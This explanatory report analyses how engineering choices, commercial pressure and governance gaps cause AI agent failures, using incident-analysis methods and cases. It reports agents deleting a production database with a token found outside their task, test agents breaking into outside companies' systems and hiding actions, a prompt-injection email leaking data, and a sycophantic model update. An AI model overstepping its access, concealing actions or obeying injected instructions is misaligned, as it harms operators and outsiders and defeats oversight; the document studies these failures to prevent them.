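# Human causes of AI agent failures: careless engineering, commercial pressure and gaps in governance

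## What AI agents do and who decides how they are deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose how. Its tools may run code, change files, send messages or call online services. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. The access that makes agents useful also lets them delete live data, expose private information or overload another company's systems. The AI model's behaviour is usually only part of the explanation for such failures, because people decided what the agent could access, what safeguards it had, when to deploy it and which rules applied to it.

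Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies common features. Agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A model working only as a chatbot answers a query in one pass, whereas *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an agent as gathering what it needs, acting, checking what happened and adjusting. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of receipts from a business trip, which a model without tools can read but cannot file.

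### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects outside itself.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without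 a tool call.

A hypothetical online shop runs its software in two places: production, the live system that customers depend on, and staging, a copy for testing changes. The checkout page in staging shows an error, and a programmer asks a coding agent to find the fault and fix it. The model's first reply is a tool call to read the server's log. The harness fetches the log, which shows the checkout program calling a payment test service at an address that no longer exists. The next call opens the settings file, and another corrects the address. The agent then restarts the staging server and makes a test purchase, which goes through. The model's last reply contains no tool call, only a short message to the programmer about the old address. Nobody wrote out these steps beforehand, and if the log had shown a full disk, the later calls would have been different.

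The shop rents its servers from a hosting company, whose systems accept a restart command only with a token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a service with the rights attached to it. (Bolin uses "token" in another, unrelated sense common among engineers, for the small units of text that a model processes.) The hosting company's systems check the token and its rights, but not the reason for the command. If the shop's token also carries rights over production, a command to restart or erase production will also work.

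Security engineers guard against this with least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. For the checkout fault, that means a token that can only restart the staging server. IMDA applies the rule to tools as well as data. For example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need a web search tool.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes agents that start work without a request, either on a timer or when a message arrives. Unless someone has set up a stopping point, a person may see nothing between the first instruction and the final message.

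Some limits on an agent are written into its prompt, while others are enforced by the systems it runs on. The Codex prompt includes instructions on which folders the model may change and when to ask for permission. Codex also runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that restricts what a command can access. According to Bolin, that sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. In the shop, the hosting company's restart tool would fall outside it. An instruction to leave production alone may influence the model's output, but a harmful command to production will fail if the agent's token has no production rights. In version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026, IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction in the prompt.

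IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do next. The shop's agent has a lot of autonomy but, with a narrow token, a small action-space. A company can also do the reverse by letting an agent change files and browse the web but requiring approval at every step. People decide both settings and can adjust either without changing the model.

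Some evidence suggests that these settings shape failures. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. They conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how it is deployed as well as on the model, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in two set-ups. All 12 types occurred both where a person took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone. Where it worked largely alone, the harm included irreversible actions and damage to people who had never used the agent. The conclusion rests on a comparison of press reports and similar accounts. Wang and colleagues did not run the same model in two set-ups, and they caution that their counts describe the public record rather than how often agents fail.

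### Who decides what

Five parties make the decisions behind an agent at work. The table places each of them in the invented shop.

| Party | In the shop | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How it trains and tests the model, and what it tells customers about the model's limits |
| Agent developer | The company that sells the coding agent | Standing instructions, built-in tools, default permissions, the points at which the agent stops for approval |
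| Platform provider | The hosting company | Which rights a token can carry, which commands need a second confirmation, whether customers can recover deleted data |
| Deployer | The shop | Whether to use an agent, for which tasks, with which tokens and under whose supervision |
| User | The programmer who asked for the repair | The goal, the wording of the request, and approvals along the way |

Other accounts divide the roles slightly differently. The first version of IMDA's framework treats suppliers of tools that connect agents to outside systems as a separate group. The European Union's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, distinguishes providers of models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can be the user of another when several work together.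 A harmful action may then result from an AI's request, some steps removed from anything a person typed.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both model developer and agent developer for Codex, because it trains the models and builds the harness. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, is both agent developer and deployer, because it builds an agent platform and uses an agent built on it for its own internal IT requests. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to production and to security settings. Dayos reports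 saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows what a deployer can decide but not how well the decision worked.

Responsibility is also divided within a deployer. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders define what the organisation may use agents for and which data the agents may access, product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set the minimum safeguards. Employees who use the agents have to follow the policies and report faults. If "the shop" gave its agent too much access, then, a director may have approved the wrong use, a programmer may have picked the wrong token, or the security team may never have written down what a suitable token looks like.

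The party with the most control does not always have the most information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for whoever builds and deploys an agent, which covers both the agent developer and the deployer. The operator controls the goals, instructions, tools and loop. The company that hosts the model sees only the text that passes in and out of it, not the tools or what they do in the world. But an agent developer cannot inspect how someone else trained the model. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the agent developer must rely on the model developer's assurances, and that the model developer is better placed to deal with some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data.

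This makes it easy for each party to blame the next. Anthropic argues that the security of agents depends on choices by every party involved, and it urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. This is sound engineering advice, but it also suits a model developer because it places part of the burden on customers. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have at times shifted the management of risk onto end users, which works badly when the people responsible lack practical control. For example, the programmer in the shop cannot redesign the hosting company's tokens, however carefully they word a request.

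### How human causes combine

Suppose that a month later the order records in staging become corrupted, and the programmer again asks the agent for a fix. The agent runs a command that replaces all the orders with sample data, which is routine in staging. But the settings file contains the address of the production database, and the agent's token lets it change both systems, so the command erases the orders of real customers.

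The model's output was at fault, because no step in the loop checked which database the address belonged to. Three human causes lie behind the loss as well, each at a different level:

- An act or omission. An engineer reused an old token with rights over everything, although the hosting company offered narrower ones. This is careless engineering.
- A motive. The engineer's manager had promised to have the agent running before the holiday sales, and a review of its access would have taken a week. This is commercial pressure.
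- A missing rule or responsibility. Nobody at the shop had the job of approving tokens for agents. The security team assumed that the product team did it, the product team assumed the opposite, and no outside standard required the shop to name anyone. This is a governance gap, a risk that no rule, standard or responsible person effectively covers.

These explanations are compatible because each covers a different part of the failure. The token allowed the command to reach production. A competent engineer left the token as it was because of the deadline, and nobody caught the shortcut because the approval was missing. Even if the deadline is proven, the token may still have been a bad choice and the shop's rules may still have been inadequate.

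The token, the deadline and the missing approval rule differ in how surely a remedy would have worked. A narrow token would have blocked the command whatever the manager had promised. An extra week would have helped only if the shop had used it for a competent review, and an approval rule only if people had followed it. The command was the immediate trigger. The other three were contributing factors, meaning conditions or decisions that made the incident more likely or worse. In a real case, accident analysts have to show that each factor played a part. The existence of a deadline doesn't prove that anyone cut corners because of it.

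Some agent failures have fewer human causes than others. Chocron and colleagues list overbroad goals, faulty stopping conditions and misconfigured tools among the mistakes of well-meaning operators, but add that an agent on a long task may also pursue intermediate goals that no operator specified or foresaw. This can surprise even a careful deployer, but the deployer still decides in advance how much the agent can access.

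In law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that was owed, and a court or other authority decides whether a case meets that test. In ordinary speech the word means carelessness, which is how Chocron and colleagues use it when they write of "ordinary negligence" by people who misconfigure agents.

Agents that a company is only testing are also relevant here once they reach real systems. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. OpenAI separately found unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected. OpenAI had not released the agent to a customer. It was both the model's developer and its deployer, and its agent broke into the systems of a company outside the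 test.

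## How investigators trace a failure to human decisions

The case of the shop's lost orders was invented, so its causes were known from the start. A real investigator starts with the damage and works back to the command that caused it, then to whatever made that command possible. How far back they get depends on their method, which determines what they look for, and on the records people kept.

### Sorting the causes

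Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for analysing incidents that involve AI agents. They borrow from human factors research, the study of how people make mistakes at work. It treats an accident as the end of a chain that may begin with an organisation's habits and finish with one person's slip. Aviation investigators use a scheme of this kind, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

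For agents, Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are the agent's training data and feedback, learning method, standing instructions and harness, which stay the same across uses. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the wording of the task, the agent's tools and the information it comes across. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They use "cognitive" as a label for faults visible in the agent's output, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

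The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but the other two kinds of factor produce it. A fault in a coding agent's harness can cause a failure of observation. If the harness passes on only some of the error messages on the screen, the model cannot act on the rest. Context can also cause a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's past orders through a service that limits the number of requests. When the agent exceeds the limit, the same model gives generic advice instead of personal advice.

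Each kind of factor leaves its own traces. The table applies the framework to the shop.

| Kind of factor | In the shop | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness ran database commands without checking which system they would reach | Harness logs, technical documentation, a log of changes to each version |
| Contextual | The settings file held the production address, and the token had rights over production | The programmer's request, the files the agent read, the tools' documentation and access rights |
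| Cognitive | The agent overlooked the address, or read it without connecting it to production | The model's reasoning text, its replies and its tool calls |

Many models write reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Ezell and colleagues count this text, along with the replies and tool calls, as evidence for all three kinds of factor, but they warn that the reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action. To test a suspected cause, an investigator may need to rerun the incident, which requires the exact model version, its settings and access to the system.

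The EchoLeak case shows how little anyone can conclude without such records. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the fault after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the harness had failed to filter the malicious text and that Copilot had access to an inbox where an attacker could place it. They could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and a remedy for one of these faults may not fix the other.

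Chocron and colleagues sort unintended failures by their source. Agent-side failures include misread goals and harmful intermediate objectives. Operator-side failures include software that retries a request without limit and instructions as broad as "resolve all complaints". In environment-side failures, outside content such as a poisoned web page redirects the agent. They aim to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it, and a rough sorting is enough for that.

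Chocron and colleagues' classification has two weaknesses as a guide to human causes. First, it assigns a failure to a single category even when several people may have contributed. In one of their examples, an agent instructed to reduce the number of customers who cancel finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. They classify this as an agent-side failure, but somebody also set a target without saying which methods were off limits. Second, the "agent-side" category includes the model developer's choices about training, so it treats one company's decisions as features of the software. Ezell and colleagues avoid both problems by letting several factors apply at once and by counting training as a system factor. Where a factor could fit two categories, they advise choosing the one that points to a fix.

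Their framework's detailed list of factors for agents includes nothing on deadlines, staffing or who approved what, although two of the four levels in HFACS cover management. An investigator using the framework could establish that the shop's token was too broad without ever asking why a competent engineer left it that way. The answer is in emails, budgets and interviews, which are not among the records the framework lists. Older accident models do cover these management decisions.

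### Layers of defence and chains of control

An accident model is a general picture of how accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that a model's assumptions shape how investigators work, and therefore what they find. In the domino model of the 1930s, four of the five dominoes mainly concern the person who made the mistake, so an investigator who uses it will tend to find a person at fault.

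The British psychologist James Reason moved attention to the organisation. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected". In *Human error: models and management* (2000), Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops some errors but has holes that let others through, and harm follows when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers and can go unnoticed for years. These conditions may weaken a defence directly, as an unworkable procedure does, or make mistakes more likely, as time pressure does.

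After the shop's accident, an investigator following Reason would list every defence that should have stopped a wrong command from causing the loss of orders: a check in the harness, the limits on the token, a confirmation step at the hosting company, a backup. They would then ask why each one was weak or missing and whose decision that was. Because the agent, rather than a person, performed the last unsafe act, nearly all the human causes in the shop are latent, and some date from weeks before the accident. An investigator who looked only at the people present that day would find that a programmer had typed a reasonable request and would miss these earlier causes.

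The image also fits agents badly in one respect. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's version the holes open and close at random, and an accident happens when they line up by chance. But a token with too many rights leaves a hole open until someone replaces the token, and an agent that meets an obstacle may keep trying other routes. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days in its analysis of the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. At that rate, a company can't rely on chance to keep its weak points from lining up.

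Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the deeper assumption that an accident requires something to fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she discusses the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs probably sent a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, which was normal behaviour for the sensors, and the software then shut off the engines, as it was meant to do on touchdown. The designers had not foreseen how these parts would interact.

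The Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson introduced in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. It starts with constraints, which are rules about what must not happen. A hierarchy of controllers has to enforce them, from legislators and regulators through managers and engineers down to operators and software. Each controller gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback from it, and acts on a process model, Leveson's term for the controller's picture of what is happening there. Accidents occur when nobody has set the necessary constraint, when a controller fails to enforce it, or when a controller's process model no longer matches the facts.

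In the shop, the constraint would be that no agent deletes production data without a person's confirmation. The hosting company's systems worked as designed when they checked the token and found it valid. The programmer believed that the agent could reach only staging, and the security team believed that the product team approved tokens. Neither received feedback that would have corrected the belief. An investigator using STAMP would map who controlled whom, then ask what each party was supposed to prevent, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed sensible at the time.

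Investigators would find much of the same evidence with either model. The main difference concerns the approval rule that the shop never had. Someone looking for holes in existing defences can easily miss a defence that nobody built, whereas a diagram of controls shows a constraint with nobody assigned to it. STAMP is therefore better for finding governance gaps, but it takes more work because investigators have to consult people far from the accident. It also does not rank the causes they find.

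### A precedent: the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and one Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car was not an agent built on a language model, but it operated under a similar arrangement, in which software acted, a person supervised it, a company chose the set-up and a state allowed the test.

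The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in order to prevent more of them, and does not decide legal fault. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, divided the causes as follows:

- **The operator.** The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.
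- **The company.** Uber's group contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board called all three a consequence of the group's inadequate safety culture.
- **The state regulator.** The Arizona Department of Transportation contributed through insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

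The board also listed the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor.

The phrase "safety culture" referred to specific findings. The group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. Arizona had no process for examining a company's safety plans before it approved a test.

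The report also found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched her between categories such as vehicle and bicycle, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while the automated system was driving.

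The statement of probable cause doesn't name any of these faults, though it does mention inadequate risk assessment. Someone who read only that statement would learn that a distracted employee caused the death and that her employer and the state had made it more likely, but not that the car had more than five seconds of warning. The full report is a good model for agent investigations because it follows the causes from the driver's seat to the regulator and examines the machine as well. But its summary shows how a single "probable cause" can draw attention back to the person nearest the accident.

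The criminal case was even narrower in scope because prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Hindsight, stopping points and blame

All these methods start from a known bad outcome, and knowing the outcome distorts judgement, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, the broad token was one of perhaps hundreds of shortcuts in the company, most of which never hurt anyone, but it looks like an obvious danger once an agent has used it to delete a database.

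Investigators can reduce hindsight bias but not remove it. They can rely on what people wrote before the accident. A warning that an engineer filed and a manager closed is much stronger evidence than an expert's later opinion that the risk was obvious. They can also ask, as Leveson does, why a decision made sense to the person who made it, which shows what information that person lacked. It also helps to look at similar cases that ended well. If most companies reuse tokens in the same way, the practice may still be dangerous, but following it is weak evidence that the company that had the accident was careless.

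Deciding where to stop is harder. Every cause has causes of its own, and no fact about an accident marks one as the root. An inquiry into the Uber crash could have stopped at the phone, at the reduction to one operator, at the lack of a safety manager or at Arizona's permissive approach. Leveson says that in practice people stop when they reach a familiar kind of event, a departure from a rule or something they know how to fix, or when they run out of information. She also cites the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who observed that investigators find it difficult to trace a cause backwards "through" a human being, and that operators therefore often end up as the explanation.

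Tracing a failure back through a model is difficult because an outsider can read what an agent did but usually cannot see the training behind it. The investigation may therefore end at the most obvious human error, or at "the AI went rogue", which is no better an explanation. The practical response is to list the contributing factors instead of looking for a single root cause, and to trace each factor back to a point where somebody could have acted differently and has the power to do so next time. Choosing that point still takes judgement, but other people can see the choice and dispute it. A company that reports on itself can also choose a convenient place to stop. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

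Critics of the search for human causes worry that blaming people hides faults in the model. If investigators conclude that an engineer misconfigured a network, the company will fix the network but not the model, which will do something similar wherever the next gap appears.

Anthropic's incidents of 2026 lend this objection some support. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave the models access to the open internet. It first called the incidents an "operational failure", according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. In September, when it disclosed a fourth case, it also reported two recurring problems in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude discounted or misread evidence that it was on the live internet. The other was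 recklessness, a willingness to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. The first label was accurate but incomplete, and a company that acted on it alone would have repaired its test environment without changing the models.

The fourth case shows how closely human decisions and a model's reasoning can be linked in a failure. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to leave the task and could not. It then used an internet connection it was not supposed to have to find and take over a stranger's machine. People had left that connection open, told the model it had no internet access, and provided no way out of a broken exercise. The model considered that the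 machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it never gave that as the likely explanation.

Others who examined such incidents also think the set-up is only part of the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face argued that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These occurred at several leading developers, so one company's careless network settings cannot explain them all.

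Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and infer a faulty model from a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intentions. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found more innocent explanations. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe the whole network as an exercise has a different fault from one that knows the company is real. A company may also find it convenient to blame an incident on a surprising property of advanced AI rather than on an open connection that its staff should have closed.

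An investigator has to examine both the model and its set-up, and can partly separate their effects by asking what would have happened if one had been different. It is almost certain that none of Anthropic's four incidents could have reached an outside organisation without an internet connection, whatever the model's reasoning. A more cautious model might have stopped even with the connection open, but to test this, researchers would have to put other models, or differently trained versions of the same one, in the same situation. Public incident reports cannot replace such tests, which is one reason Wang and colleagues' comparison of 695 incidents could not settle how much the set-up contributes.

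Even when a failure is attributed to the model, human decisions are part of the explanation, since a developer chose how to train it. But a choice that contributed to a failure was not necessarily careless. Ezell and colleagues recall an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have caused the problem in combination. The failure can be traced to human decisions, but it is unclear what a careful engineer would have done differently beyond testing the changes together.

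### How little investigators get

Uber's investigators had the car's data, video of the operator and the company's internal documents, but people who study agent failures usually have only a company's blog post. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a ledger kept by Manifold Security, which by 30 October 2026 listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The root cause was fully disclosed in 24 per cent of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12 per cent. Ninety-two per cent of the core details of the agents' set-ups, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

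Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security products, including a platform that maps what agents connect to. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) covered the platform's launch in April. IT Brew does not explain how Manifold decided that a root cause was "fully" disclosed, and that judgment must depend on where Manifold thinks a search for causes should stop. It is easier to check whether a report names the model version, and companies named it even less often than they fully disclosed a root cause.

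The 70-day figure combines slow detection with slow disclosure, because the clock starts at the agent's first action. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August and disclosed it on 9 September. Its earlier search of 141,006 test sessions had missed the set that contained this one. A rule that only sped up announcements would have done little in this case, because most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. The ledger also leaves out every incident that nobody made public.

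Investigators who start late may find that the logs they need have been deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If an outsider first heard of an incident 70 days after it happened, logs on the 30-day schedule would be gone unless someone had already decided to keep them. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They recommend a longer initial period where an agent can, for example, spend a user's money. They acknowledge that these logs contain private data and that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing them.

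Public databases can show what kinds of harm people report, but seldom whether an engineer, a manager or a training method caused the harm in a particular case. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development draw on news articles, which rarely include activity logs or details of the system.

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, companies should log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing the investigation. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive anyone. To find the causes, they would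 then ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with its source.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The proposal concentrates on what drives a model's behaviour. Interviews with staff could also reveal deadlines and ignored warnings, but only if investigators ask about them.

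METR's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to research. Their 91-page report, alongside a separate Redwood investigation, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and had often tried to hide what they had done. The scope left much less room to examine decisions inside the company, which matter most for human causes.

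Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for METR's review of its four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. As of 5 November 2026, METR's list of publications contained no report on the result.

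Both investigations depended on the consent of the company being examined. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked OpenAI to release the logs of the Hugging Face incident, but such a request does not oblige a company to comply. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. They call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, much as the NTSB can after a crash.

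Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including the chip maker Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. Participating companies would disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. This would help investigators who might otherwise find that the logs had expired, but only at companies that choose to join.

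## Careless engineering: exposed credentials, unsafe defaults and weak backups

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and customer records. Two of the four companies involved in the set-up published detailed accounts within days, so outsiders know more about this case than about most agent failures, though each company had a reason to blame someone else. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the view of PocketOS, which he founded, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives that of Railway, the platform that hosted the database.

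### From a staging task to a lost database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.

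The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched the computer and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains for its services. The agent used it to send a single deletion command to Railway's API, which programs use to give commands to the hosting company's systems. The token was valid, so Railway's systems deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

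The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

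The table sets out the human decisions behind each step.

| Step | Decision that allowed it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work in staging | Running it on a computer that also held a working Railway token | PocketOS |
| It tries to fix the mismatch without asking | How to train the model to handle obstacles; when the harness stops for approval | Anthropic; Cursor, and possibly PocketOS through its settings |
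| It finds the token | Keeping a long-lived token in a readable file | PocketOS |
| The token works for deletion | Creating a token with the widest access; designing a creation page that did not make narrower choices obvious | PocketOS; Railway |
| One command deletes the volume | Letting the API delete at once, with no confirmation and no undo | Railway |
| The backups seem lost | Linking backups to the volume; keeping no recent copy elsewhere | Railway; PocketOS |
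| The data comes back | Keeping extra off-site copies, the likely source of the recovery | Railway |

The decisions of Cursor and Anthropic are the least documented. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation of guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment. He also cites an earlier case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, but he does not show that the same bug was involved here. The guardrails may have missed the deletion because the agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests, which may be harder for a filter to recognise than an ordinary delete command. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, which would affect how much responsibility Cursor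 bears for this step.

### Where PocketOS and Railway disagree

Crane writes that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that a token made for domain settings could delete data. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token if he had known. He also says that every Railway token had unlimited rights and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years.

Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens. A token could cover a single workspace or a single project, and customers could restrict a project token to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest option. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job needed.

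The two accounts agree that the token was too broad and that the page did little to prevent this. Crane was wrong to say that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he may still have lacked a suitable one. Workspace and project tokens restrict commands to a particular workspace or project, but PocketOS needed a token that permitted only certain commands. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume, but it could not have managed the domains of live services. Abdelwahab lists no project token limited to domain changes. Railway did offer more specific permissions through a login system designed for outside applications, which is not an obvious choice for a programmer who wants to change a domain name.

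Railway's deletion rules are harder to defend. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, while a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any valid command. That is a reason not to demand confirmation, because a script can't answer a question its author did not expect, but it is a much weaker reason not to offer an undo, since a script can carry on while the deleted data stays recoverable.

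Railway's leaders may not have known about the gap. Crane reports that Jake Cooper, the chief executive, responded to the news with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." In Leveson's terms, his process model of the API did not match the API customers were using.

The accounts of the backups also differ. Crane quotes Railway's documentation ("wiping a volume deletes all backups") and argues that copies stored with the original are not backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. He does not say which copies Railway used for the recovery. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS that weekend, because it could not reach either kind of copy and Railway could not promise that either would work.

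The documentation had warned customers, although Crane complains that the warning was buried. A recent backup stored with another company would not have stopped the agent, but it would have let PocketOS restore its service without waiting for Railway.

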